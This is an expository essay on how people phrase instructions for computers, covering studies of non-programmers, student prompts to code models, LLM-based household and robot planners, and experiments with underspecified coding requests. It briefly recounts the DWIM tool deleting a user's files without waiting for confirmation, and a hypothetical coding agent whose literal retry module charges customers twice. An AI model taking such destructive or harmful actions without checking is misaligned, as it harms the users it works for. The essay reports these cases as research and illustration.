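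The 1974 experiment *Programming by non-programmers* points towards the second explanation. The experimenters supplied a set of English commands, and people without programming experience only had to arrange them into programs that sorted names. They did worse when a name could qualify in either of two ways, and when a test involved "not". Because the commands were supplied, finding the right words can't have been the whole difficulty. Miller's fourth problem also contains an "or", but it needs all three files as well, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from each.

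### "Make a list of everyone over 50"

One student's answer to the second problem, slightly reworded, shows most of what Miller found:

1. Go to the personal file.
2. List every employee over 50.
3. Take this list to the salary file.
4. List the people on it who earn more than $8 an hour.
5. Put the final list in alphabetical order.

Step 2 deals with the whole file at once. In Fortran, which many students were learning at the time, a programmer would have written a loop that takes the first record, compares the age with 50, copies the name if the age is higher, goes to the next record, and stops after the last one. Miller's students hardly ever wrote like this. In the four search problems, 92 to 95% of their instructions for making new lists were about groups of people, and they tested whole sets of records together at similar rates.

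Miller's students lost no information by writing instructions for whole groups instead of loops. "Every employee over 50" is as exact as a loop that checks each employee's age, and a computer can carry it out if its language has operations on groups. Miller pointed out that the programming language APL already had such operations, and today's database languages have them too. This difference between people and computers has shrunk because language designers added the operations that Miller's students had assumed.

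The missing "otherwise" is more awkward. Step 2 doesn't specify what to do about an employee who is 50 or younger, and none of the students wrote a full "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". Miller informally showed a similar fragment to about two dozen people with no programming training and asked whether they would know what to do when the person was not over 50. Nearly all said that of course you just go on to the next person. Miller compared this to the instruction on shampoo labels to rinse and repeat, which would never end if followed literally.

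When instructions for a search leave out the "otherwise" branch, everyone knows it means to do nothing. But suppose a shop's instructions are to give a refund if the customer has a receipt. The missing branch could be a refusal, a credit note or a call to the manager. An executor familiar with shops knows that all of these happen, but not which one this owner wants.

The third habit was relying on context. "It" in step 4 means the list from step 2, and "the final list" in step 5 means the one from step 4. Miller found that 42% of references to data needed information from outside their own step. For 18%, the previous step was enough, and the other 24% needed earlier steps, the problem itself or general knowledge. Students also left out what they were measuring, as when they wrote about people "who make more than 8 dollars an hour" without mentioning the wage entry in the file. Ordinary verbs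 need context too. Someone who writes "add up the tickets, then add up the prices" probably wants the tickets counted and the prices summed.

Miller concluded that computers would be unable to handle unrestricted English for a number of years, because they would need so much knowledge of the world. That was true for about four decades. Language models now resolve most references of this kind easily, and they can handle the case of the 49-year-old employee. Miller also doubted that an English interface would by itself turn anyone into a programmer, and the experiments with models are relevant to that question.

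### The superbug

Miller made up a second example to show how differently people and programs arrange the same instructions. The English version begins with instructions to pack large red decorations, twelve to a box, and to make up 200 boxes. The instructions to stop at five o'clock if the work isn't finished, and to pack only unbroken decorations, come afterward. A person reads all of the instructions before starting, but a computer that followed them one line at a time would fill 200 boxes, some of them with broken decorations, before reaching the line about breakages.

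Miller's illustrative program for the same job puts the conditions first and nests the packing deep inside them. It has a mistake of its own, at least if the computer reads it as most programming languages would. Only the outermost loop checks the time, and the loop that fills 200 boxes runs inside it. The computer would pack all 200 before checking the time, and if it finished at three o'clock it would start on another 200. Whoever wrote "until 5:00 PM" around the program seems to have pictured something that watches the clock throughout, as a person would.

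Roy Pea, who studied how students learn to program, described this kind of mistake in 1986. One of his examples begins with a line that prints "hello" if the size is 10, followed by lines that count the size up from 1 to 10. The computer tests the size only once, at the first line, before the counting starts, but many students expected it to print "hello" when the size reached 10. Pea traced such errors to a single "superbug", his term for the belief that a hidden mind somewhere in the machine can work out what the programmer intends.

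Meanwhile, some engineers were trying to give users a little of what the superbug led them to expect. *Toward Natural Language Computation* (Biermann and Ballard, 1980) described NLC, a system that let a person at a display terminal do a limited amount of programming in English. It worked on tables of numbers. A user could type "add x1 to y2", see the result immediately, and then tell the system to repeat the command five times or for every entry in a row. This suited people who think in terms of groups of items, and it let them correct mistakes as they went, as in the spoken version of the sandwich exercise. Limiting the subject to tables reduced how much NLC had to guess, much as limiting it to ships and ports had done for DEACON.

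Warren Teitelman took a riskier approach with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which he built for Lisp programmers. When a programmer used a name the computer didn't recognise, DWIM substituted a similar one, sometimes after asking for confirmation. This was very useful for typing errors. Programmers also tell a story about a version at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the editor marked backup copies with a dollar sign. Someone typed a command to delete every file whose name ended in that sign, but there were none. DWIM displayed a message saying it assumed the user meant "delete everything", and began deleting files without waiting for a reply. The user stopped it after losing a few files.

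With a language model, the superbug is no longer simply an error, because the model does interpret requests. A beginner who expects it to understand "the final list" will usually be right, but one who expects it to know facts that are only in the user's head will be wrong. However well a model interprets English, it can't recover those facts from a request that doesn't contain them. Beginners who write prompts have to judge which facts these are.

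### Vocabulary or missing information

Students who struggle with code-writing models often suspect that they would succeed if they knew the proper technical terms. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation against the alternative that the students leave out information the model needs.

StudentEval is a set of 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had each completed exactly one programming course. Each student tried eight problems from a pool of 48. For every problem, the student saw a function's name, its inputs, and three to five examples of what it should return, then described the function in English. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, wrote the code from the name, inputs and description, without seeing the examples. The student then learned whether the code returned the right results for the examples, and could try again or give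 up.

In one problem, the function has to compute a grocery bill. A student told the model to multiply quantity by price for each item, add up the results, and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. Most people would explain it this way. For six eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves at $3.50, with 7% tax, this calculation gives 15.4401. The example required 15.44, so the code failed. The student added that the model should shorten results with more than two decimal places to two, and the new code passed.

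Even the successful prompt is ambiguous, because "shorten" can mean rounding or cutting off the extra digits. Both methods turn 15.4401 into 15.44, and none of the three examples shows which one is meant. With a 6% tax, the same groceries come to 15.2958, which becomes 15.30 if the code rounds and 15.29 if it cuts off the extra digits.

To find out how much vocabulary matters, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 of the prompts and changed one technical term at a time, for example replacing "integers" with "whole numbers" wherever it occurred. They made 65 kinds of substitution, covering 12 programming concepts. They then had two versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, write 200 programs for each prompt, and compared the success rates with and without the substitutions. The effects were mostly weak. Some substitutions lowered the success rate, but replacing a student's odd term with the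 standard one rarely raised it. Students who know the right terms do write better prompts, but apparently because they also know what to include.

To study missing information, experienced teachers listed the facts that a prompt for each problem needed to convey, and called them clues. The grocery bill problem had eight clues, including the rounding. The teachers then followed 303 attempts at 33 problems from the first prompt to the last, and recorded every clue a student added, removed or reworded. Prompts that lacked a clue almost always failed.

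On the grocery problem, most students noticed the rounding and succeeded on their second try. One student who missed it began with a prompt that had most of the clues, made a trivial change, and then added detail about the input list, which the prompt had already described well enough. The student's fourth prompt added a missing clue, but not the one about rounding, and the student then gave up. Many others had reached the same point and succeeded by mentioning the rounding. Students who got stuck like this often kept rewording what they had already written. They behaved as though the model had all the facts and had merely misunderstood them, which is a fairly clear example of the superbug.

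The result about clues is partly circular, because the teachers chose the clues by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain. The vocabulary result doesn't have this problem, since the researchers changed the words and measured the effect. But they only swapped terms, so their experiment can't show that a muddled sentence works as well as a clear one.

The set-up also made the students' job harder than necessary. They had an example that showed the rounding, but the model did not receive it. Someone using a model today can paste examples into the request, though this helps only people who have examples and have worked them out correctly.

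### Writers who misunderstand the task

In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) recruited 242 adults online and paired them up. Of the 242, 72 passed a short test of programming knowledge. In each pair, a sender described four small tasks in writing and a receiver had to carry them out. The tasks ranged from reporting the largest number in a list to counting how often the digit 7 appears in certain multiples of 11 and 13.

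The researchers had to explain each task to the sender without providing sentences to copy, so they presented it as a story. Finding the largest number became a search for the apartment that would let a tenant pay rent the most days late, with irrelevant details about the move. The sender had to leave all of this out of the instructions. Both people then answered four test cases per task, two ordinary and two unusual.

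Receivers got 52% of the test cases right. Senders got only 66%, even though they had the original explanation in front of them rather than a rephrased version. Some tasks were easy to compute but easy to misread. When asked how many even numbers were in a list, many of the people who failed wrote down the even numbers instead of counting them.

The researchers also gave the senders' descriptions to several models, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best. When it answered directly, it got 59.8% of the test cases right, more than the human receivers did. When it wrote Python programs instead, they got 45.6% of the test cases right and passed every test on 36% of the tasks.

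They then read 100 of the descriptions closely. Forty-five contained everything a reader needed, and for those GPT-4's programs got an average of 3.47 of the four test cases right. Thirty-three contained none of the necessary information, and the average fell to 1.27. Part of that 1.27 is luck, because four of the twelve tasks have only two possible answers. Forty-three descriptions included nothing about how to handle unusual cases. This is the same omission as the missing "otherwise", but in tasks where the answer was not obvious.

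These figures are consistent with Lucchetti and colleagues' conclusion that missing information matters most, but in 31 of the 100 descriptions the sender made a different mistake and described a related task instead of the right one. For example, one task was to report whether some number of $1 and $5 bills added up exactly to a target, and a sender turned this into whether "you have the exact amount needed". Another sender left out information instead, using the names Small and Big for the numbers of bills without explaining that Small meant ones and Big meant fives. A careful reader can notice undefined names but has no way to tell that a clear description is of the wrong task, so even a perfect executor would produce the wrong result from it.

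This supports Miller's second explanation. Receivers, both human and GPT-4, did better when the sender had answered more test cases correctly. They also did modestly better when the sender was a programmer, getting 0.43 more of the four test cases right on average.

In a second experiment, 95 people wrote instructions directly for GPT-4. The tasks, shown mainly as pictures, were harder and closer to everyday life, such as working out a bill with special offers or a room schedule. Participants got 54% of the test cases right themselves, while GPT-4 got 40% when it answered directly and 18% when it wrote code.

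Only 22 of the 100 descriptions that the researchers examined were complete. This time GPT-4 did poorly even with complete descriptions, and its programs got an average of just 0.7 of the four test cases right. Current models would do far better on tasks of this size, but the other 78 descriptions would still be missing something. In 23 of the 100, the sender hadn't made clear what the task was supposed to produce.

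Writing for a machine doesn't seem to have made people switch to step-by-step instructions. Sixteen of the 100 descriptions written for GPT-4 took that form, compared with 13 of the 100 that people had written for each other. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants were different. The difference between writers with and without programming experience was clearer. Programmers used more words such as "otherwise", which Miller's students had managed without, while non-programmers left more of the conditions implicit.

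In the second experiment, adding examples to the descriptions helped GPT-4 write code that passed about 0.4 more test cases out of four, on average. But among participants asked for examples, half of the non-programmers' descriptions and more than a third of the programmers' contained at least one wrong example. Descriptions with only wrong examples scored markedly lower than those with only correct ones.

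Some of the pairs in the first experiment could also discuss a description before the receiver answered, but this made no measurable difference. Receivers raised something about only 27% of the descriptions, and not all of their questions were relevant. In a task about choosing lengths of scrap wood for a door, for example, one receiver asked whether there was enough wood glue. Questions about the inputs and outputs were the most useful, improving the exchange about 60% of the time.

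The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to give feedback on anything unclear, and it did so for 81% of the descriptions, usually making more than one point. It once asked whether the client needed to pay for the free smoothie. Scores were about 0.3 of a test case lower with each real shortcoming it identified, presumably because worse descriptions have more shortcomings, and about 0.3 higher with each useful reply from the sender. Programmers replied to the feedback on 44 of 45 descriptions, while non-programmers, whose descriptions received more feedback, replied on 71 of 101.

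## Language models and robots given household tasks

If you ask a current language model how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, it will normally mention opening the jars, although you never said they were closed.

### How a model learns to open the jar

A language model learns by predicting text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable.

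Recipes rarely mention lids, for the same reason the students' recipes didn't. But lids appear in plenty of other text, such as stories in which somebody can't get one off, advice for people with arthritis, and lesson plans for the sandwich exercise. A passage in which a knife goes into a jar also implies that the jar is open. A model predicts all this text better if it has learned that lids come off before knives go in. A model that has learned this is likely to write "open the jar" before "scoop out the peanut butter" when somebody asks for the steps.

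This method supplies the usual step, which may be wrong in a particular kitchen. Suppose a parent tells a household robot to make sandwiches for the children, and the counter holds bread, peanut butter and jelly. If the peanut butter is already open, unscrewing the lid is the wrong step, but a camera can show that the jar is open. If one of the children is a visiting friend with a peanut allergy, the usual filling is dangerous, and neither a camera nor the large amount of text about allergies in the model's training data would reveal that this child has one. If the model were given that information, it would probably produce suitable steps, and wouldn't rely on wiping the knife with a paper towel, as the ten-step recipe does.

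Most of the early research on household planning dealt with problems like the open jar.

### Plans that sounded right

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave models the name of a chore and asked for the steps. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home in which a character can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking, opening and grabbing. Each model saw one worked example and then had to plan a different chore, such as getting a glass of milk. The test included 88 chores.

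The researchers had ten people judge whether each plan would complete the chore, and used the simulator to check whether the character could carry the plan out. Every step had to use actions and objects the simulator recognised and be possible at that point. For example, the character can't take milk out of a closed fridge.

| Who wrote the plan | Judged correct | Could be carried out |
|---|---|---|
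| GPT-2, an older and smaller model | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-3 | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, with steps converted to permitted ones | 66% | 73% |
| People, choosing from the simulator's own actions | 70% | 100% |

GPT-3's plans sounded better to the judges than the plans people had written, but the character could carry out only 8% of them. Some plans left out steps, such as opening the fridge, but many failed because of their wording. The simulator couldn't process "microwave the chocolate milk", and it accepted "switch on" for a television but not "open". Because the 8% reflects both kinds of failure, it is a poor measure of how much common sense GPT-3 lacked.

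To correct GPT-3's wording, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator permitted. A separate language model converted each permitted step and each phrase GPT-3 wrote into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The program then picked the permitted step closest in meaning to the phrase, giving some weight to the probability GPT-3 had assigned to the phrase. It added that step to the plan before GPT-3 wrote the next one, so GPT-3 always continued from something the character could do. The program also chose a worked example that resembled the new chore.

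With these changes, the character could carry out 73% of the plans, but the judges rated fewer of them correct. Some instructions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, did not match any single permitted step well, and some plans ended too soon.

The judges were not very strict about missing steps either. GPT-2's entire plan for going to sleep was "Go to bed", and Huang and colleagues found that people sometimes accepted plans like this, presumably because they filled in the rest themselves. This leniency may partly explain the high score for GPT-3's unconverted plans.

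### Choosing steps the robot can do

GPT-3 planned without any information about the room. SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a planner some of that information. It controlled a one-armed robot on wheels in an office kitchen at Google. The robot had a fixed list of skills with names such as "find a sponge". A language model estimated how likely each skill was to be the right next step, and a separate estimate gave the chance that the robot could do it from where it was. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

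p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i)

Here ℓ_π is the name of skill π, i is the person's instruction, s is the current situation, and c_π means that the skill succeeds. After each step, the system added the chosen skill to the text and scored the whole list again.

Suppose someone spills a drink and asks for help, and the robot is across the room from the sponge. This table uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

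| Skill | Right next step? | Possible from here? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Find an orange soda | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge, a sensible response to a spill, slightly higher than finding it. But the robot can't reach the sponge yet, so it goes to find it first. Once it gets there, picking up the sponge becomes possible and gets the highest score in the next round. In a real run shown in Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan*, a person who had spilled orange soda asked for something to clean it up. "Find a sponge" scored 1.00 and "find an orange soda" scored 0.14.

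Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. Raters approved 84% of the plans, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers removed the estimate of which actions were possible, the share of approved plans in the copy fell from 84% to 67%.

The estimate helped most with 11 instructions that tested whether the robot took account of the current situation. The system planned 7 of them correctly with the estimate and 2 without it. In one, the robot had to put a Coke can on the far counter when it was already holding the can, which resembles the problem of the jar that is already open.

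Spelling out the steps didn't help the planner. It got all 15 plans right for requests such as "throw away the apple", and 14 out of 15 for requests that listed the steps, such as to pick up the apple and move it to the trash.

The model needed examples of when to stop, a detail that students also forget to specify. The engineers put 17 worked plans in the prompt, each ending in "done". In a text-only test without these examples, the model found the right steps for about half of the requests, but did this and also ended the plan properly for only 10%. Even with the examples, it sometimes stopped after bringing one object when the person had asked for two.

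People taught the robots the skills by example. They wore virtual-reality headsets and steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. When the language model wrote "pick up the sponge", the robot used a skill it had already learned this way.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

SayCan always took the highest-scoring action, even when another scored nearly as high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a clarifying question. In the paper's main example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

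The language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. The robot then discards options whose confidence falls below a threshold. To set this threshold, the researchers collected N = 400 scenarios in which they knew what the person wanted, and recorded the model's confidence in the right action. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, they subtracted each confidence from 1, sorted the results from smallest to largest, and chose as q the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot does it, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

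On average, the actions the robot keeps will then include the right one at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because a poor model leaves the robot with more actions to ask about. But the new situations must resemble the 400 old ones, and the person must answer truthfully.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and Skittles. The prompt included only some of these preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials but asked for help in 92%. When it never asked, it planned correctly in 41%. In a kitchen test that included the microwave request, it planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without asking, it planned correctly in 62%.

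The bowls are partly a test of common sense, because anyone who knows that metal doesn't belong in a microwave can rule one of them out. Another of Ren and colleagues' examples depends more on personal preference. A person asks the robot to put a yellow block next to a green bowl and cares which side it goes on, but the robot can't work out the right side from knowledge about blocks.

KnowNo guarantees a success rate only on average, so a robot can meet its target and still fail people with unusual wishes, as the allergy example shows. Suppose the researchers calibrate the robot on sandwiches for 400 children, 8 of whom are allergic to peanuts, and the model is always 98% confident in peanut butter and 2% confident in jelly alone. If the target is 90%, the threshold is 98%. The robot gives every child peanut butter without asking, including the 8 with allergies, and is right 98% of the time.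 Raising the target to 99% lowers the threshold to 2%, and the robot then asks about every child.

A parent would want the robot to ask about allergies, but not about every other choice where one child in fifty differs from the rest. The basic method can't make this distinction because it treats making a sandwich that is dangerous to the child and making one the child doesn't like as the same kind of mistake.

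### Robots that make the sandwich

SayCan and KnowNo planned in words and left the movements to separate skills. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the next step to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that handles both images and text and trained it to produce robot actions directly. Robotics companies now build vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

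A robot running π0.6, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, has made a peanut butter sandwich. Benjie Holson had proposed the task as part of a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores. The robot had to scoop the peanut butter with a knife, spread it with the right force and then close the sandwich. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company thought the sandwich, a silver-medal task, was harder than using a key, the gold-medal task in the same category. Across all the chores it tried, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Holson had expected such results to take years, according to Scientific American, but the robot completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months.

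Physical Intelligence trained π0.6 further for each chore, in most cases on less than nine hours of recorded data. A comparison model that had this extra training but not π0.6's earlier training on robots never succeeded at any of the chores. The company argues that written instructions couldn't have replaced the data, because "pick up the knife" doesn't help a robot that can't yet pick up a knife, and people can't put into words how they do it.

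Nobody had to write the ten-step recipe, but people still gave the robot the procedure by demonstrating it. A demonstration of spreading shows which end of the knife to hold, how much to scoop and when to stop. The demonstrators make these choices, and the robot learns them along with the movement. If they all prefer a thick layer, the robot will probably spread one.

The company's next model, π0.7, could make the sandwich without extra training for that task, although its general training included examples. The company's paper *π0.7* (2026) explains that the training data included clumsy and failed attempts, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the engineers run the robot, they therefore name the chore and always ask for the highest quality and no mistakes, an instruction a friend making a sandwich wouldn't need.

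How much a person has to tell a robot depends on what the robot has practised. "Take out the trash" is enough, because the training covered that chore. Toasting a bagel was new, so somebody had to talk the robot through it. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a similar case with an air fryer. When told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, as students do in the spoken version of the sandwich exercise. After several rounds of coaching, the engineers used the spoken steps to train a planner, and the robot could then do the task from the short command.

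Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded with the air fryer 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with it. Inc. Russia attributes the same rise to more exact wording. The guidance consisted of more exact instructions, so both may be describing the same result. The novelty of the task is also open to dispute, since The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that one video in the training data shows a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

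Training can also make a robot ignore instructions, because models often repeat the habits in their training data even when someone asks for something else. In the π0.7 training data, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the trash and dishes in a separate bin. When researchers asked for the dishes in the trash and the rubbish in the dish bin, π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much better than earlier models did. A robot has to be able to follow even odd requests like this one if people are going to override its defaults.

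People also instruct Google's robots partly in words and partly by demonstration. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) gives "put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf" as a sample command for the model Google announced in July 2026. The person names the object and its destination, and the robot works out where to walk, when to crouch and how to grip. But 24tv.ua's *Google показала роботів* reports that Google trained each action in its demonstration video separately, using human remote control, video examples and simulation.

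Robots still have trouble using their hands. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, and it closed a zip-lock bag in 40% of attempts. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor as Google's most capable model of this type. Outside developers also still rely on examples. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to them in October, and its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), told them to upload data and train the model for their own application.

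### Whose preferences the tests measured

These experiments are fairly good evidence that models can supply the ordinary steps in a chore. They are much weaker evidence that models can tell what a particular person wants, because the person who wanted the chore done hardly ever did the judging. Huang and colleagues asked hired raters whether a plan would complete a chore. In the SayCan tests, a plan counted as good if two of three raters approved it. Such raters can recognise a normal way to fetch a snack, but they can't know whether the person who asked for it would have preferred another way. The KnowNo experiments did include hidden preferences, but the researchers invented them and supplied the right answers.

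People vary in how they do chores. Huang and colleagues compared plans that different people had written for the same chore in VirtualHome. Even in the most similar pair, the steps that both plans had in the same order made up less than half of the longer plan. Many of these differences probably don't matter to anyone, and the comparison doesn't show which ones do.

ASIMOV-Agentic, a safety test that Google introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, partly addresses the problem. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the test checks, among other things, whether a robot asks for human help when it is unsure. But a robot can be confident and still wrong about the person in front of it.

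In one of Google Research's SayCan demonstrations, a person who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, and the robot brought water and an apple. When it chose the snack, "find an apple" scored 1.00 and "find an energy bar" scored 0.00. The apple was a reasonable guess that most raters would accept, but someone who wanted the energy bar would have had to ask for it.

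## Experiments with programming requests that leave something out

To study incomplete programming requests, researchers take a task that already has tests, which pair inputs with the results a program must return, and remove something from the description while keeping the tests. The tests represent the intended result, so the person making the request doesn't have to judge the code. Researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes every test.

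Some of these experiments give the model only a short request, so it has to guess what is missing. Others put a coding agent inside an existing project whose files and records contain what the request left out.

### Ten programs for "the maximum value"

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use to test models. One exercise asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed items. In the list 3, 8.5, "apple", 7, "pear", the largest number is 8.5, the largest whole number is 7, and the last word in alphabetical order is "pear". The description doesn't specify which of these counts as the maximum, but the exercise's tests accept only the largest whole number.

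Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, repeatedly gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 this exercise. Every program it wrote returned the largest number of any kind, which would be 8.5 here. Many programmers would probably have done the same. The answer is wrong only because whoever wrote the exercise wanted something else.

Richter and Papadakis say that a model shows semantic collapse when it answers the same underspecified request several times and all its answers behave alike. They call the collapse detrimental when all the answers are wrong. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for every task. They ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that returned the same results on every input. They counted a model as having collapsed on a task if all ten of its programs fell into one group.

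Larbi, Akli and colleagues (2025) created the altered tasks for *When Prompts Go Wrong* by making MBPP descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In their own tests, 60 to 90% of the code that compiled did the wrong thing, so a user relying on error messages would have had no warning.

Richter and Papadakis found detrimental collapse on about 10 to 11% of the original MBPP tasks and on 23 to 55% of the altered ones, depending on the model and the type of alteration. GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs all behaved the same way on half of the ambiguous tasks, and on nearly half of those tasks, all ten were wrong.

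This is a problem for several published methods that treat disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of an unclear request. Claude's programs did disagree nearly three times as much on the altered tasks as on the originals, so disagreement is a useful warning. But agreement is poor evidence that the model has understood the request, because all ten answers come from the same model and share its habits. A model that always takes "average" to mean the mean will write ten matching programs even for a customer who wants the median.

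Ten answers are also too few to establish what the model's habit is. If one program in five would behave differently from the rest, the chance that ten programs include none of these is 0.8^10, or about 11%. More generally, if a fraction ε of the model's programs would differ, the chance of missing them all in k attempts is

(1 − ε)^k

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of programs would differ, you need about 300 that match. Richter and Papadakis estimated that generating that many for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391, compared with $1.30 for one program per task. Even then, you would know only how the model usually interprets the request, not what the user meant.

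They also simulated a system that asks the user a clarifying question whenever the programs disagree, with another model playing the user. GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it had reached on the originals. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, the system asked nothing because all the programs agreed on a wrong answer. Its questions could also miss the ambiguity in the task, because they were about differences between the programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the system asks about empty lists.

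### Examples that restore missing words

How much a model loses when a description becomes less clear varies enormously between sets of tasks. These are Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rates with one attempt per task:

| Tasks | Original description | Altered description | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, made ambiguous | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
| MBPP, made incomplete | 79.7% | 39.1% | 40.6 |
| MBPP, made contradictory | 79.7% | 12.9% | 66.8 |
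| HumanEval, underspecified | 92.9% | 87.9% | 5.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 30.8% | 28.5% | 2.3 |

The contradictory tasks are a special case. No program can satisfy both halves of a contradiction, and the tests accept only one half.

HumanEval is a set of 164 small hand-written problems, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. Richter and Papadakis attribute the small losses on these two sets to the example inputs and results, which stayed in the prompt after the description changed.

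In one LiveCodeBench problem, a careful reader can work out the missing conditions from an example. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of n numbers in which no two different numbers add up to k. The original specifies that the numbers are positive and all different, and the altered version doesn't. Without those conditions, negative numbers are allowed and the sum has no lower limit. But the altered prompt still includes the example that for n = 2 and k = 6, the answer is 3. This rules out negative numbers, and it also rules out repeats, since 1 and 1 would give 2. The list has to be 1 and 2.

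The comparison exaggerates how much examples help. The altered MBPP tasks came from an earlier study than the other two sets, and the researchers may have removed different amounts of information. Claude also solved less than a third of the original LiveCodeBench problems, so its pass rate had less room to fall. As a share of its original value, the pass rate fell by about 7% on LiveCodeBench and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 45% on ambiguous MBPP, which is still a large difference. But the examples in these tests were correct, whereas many of the examples that non-programmers wrote for Pickering and colleagues were wrong.

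### When deleting a line improves the code

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench problem descriptions with three kinds of change: vaguer words, one deleted constraint, and typing errors. Deleting a constraint lowered the average pass rate by 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.

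The average change on LiveCodeBench is small because gains offset most of the losses. When the researchers deleted a constraint, each model on average failed 38.7 problems that it had previously solved and solved 29.4 that it had previously failed. Stronger models lost more than average, with GPT-5-mini's pass rate falling by 4.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.5.

In one problem that improved, roads connect cities, and the program must find the shortest trip that visits them all. Suppose three roads, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, lead out from a central city. You can start at the far end of the road of length 3, go to the centre, make a return trip along the road of length 2, and finish along the road of length 4, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11. In general, the shortest trip uses each road twice, except those on the longest route between two cities, which it uses once. Here the roads total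 9 and the longest route is 7, so the shortest trip is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

With the full description, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route, so it got 14. The researchers then deleted a line limiting each road's length to between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the model wrote a correct program. Akli and colleagues think the huge number and a nearby warning about overflow had triggered a learned shortcut that didn't fit the problem.

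Vaguer wording sometimes had the same effect. In a problem about exchanging the currencies of a row of countries, one model worked backwards from the last country and ended up with 3 units instead of 5. When the description referred to "resources" and "entities", the model worked forwards and got the right answer.

These cases are reasonable evidence against filling a prompt with every detail you can think of, but much weaker evidence for leaving out what you want. Akli and colleagues classified 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion. In 36 of them, the deleted line gave a range of values or a limit on size. Such lines mostly describe the inputs the program will receive, and the user still wants the same result without them. But deleting "largest whole number" from the request about the mixed list removes the result the user wants, which the model can't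 recover by reasoning.

The explanations are also tentative. Each model had one attempt at each version of a problem, and the researchers inferred the causes by comparing the prompts and programs afterwards. They accept that some of the improvements may be due to chance.

### "Add a retry module to pay again"

For agents working in large projects, the wording of a request may not be the main difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined 45,769 tasks that a coding agent had attempted several times. The agent's success depended mostly on how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the project was. Wording mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. However, they measured features such as long sentences and ambiguous pronouns, and a request can do well on all of these while leaving out something essential.

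*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The request is sensible and its grammar is simple, but an agent that follows it literally writes code that resends the payment whenever no reply arrives.

But the shop's logs show that most payments that timed out had gone through and only the reply was lost. If 100 payments time out but 80 of them went through, the new module charges 80 customers twice, and the owner finds out when they complain.

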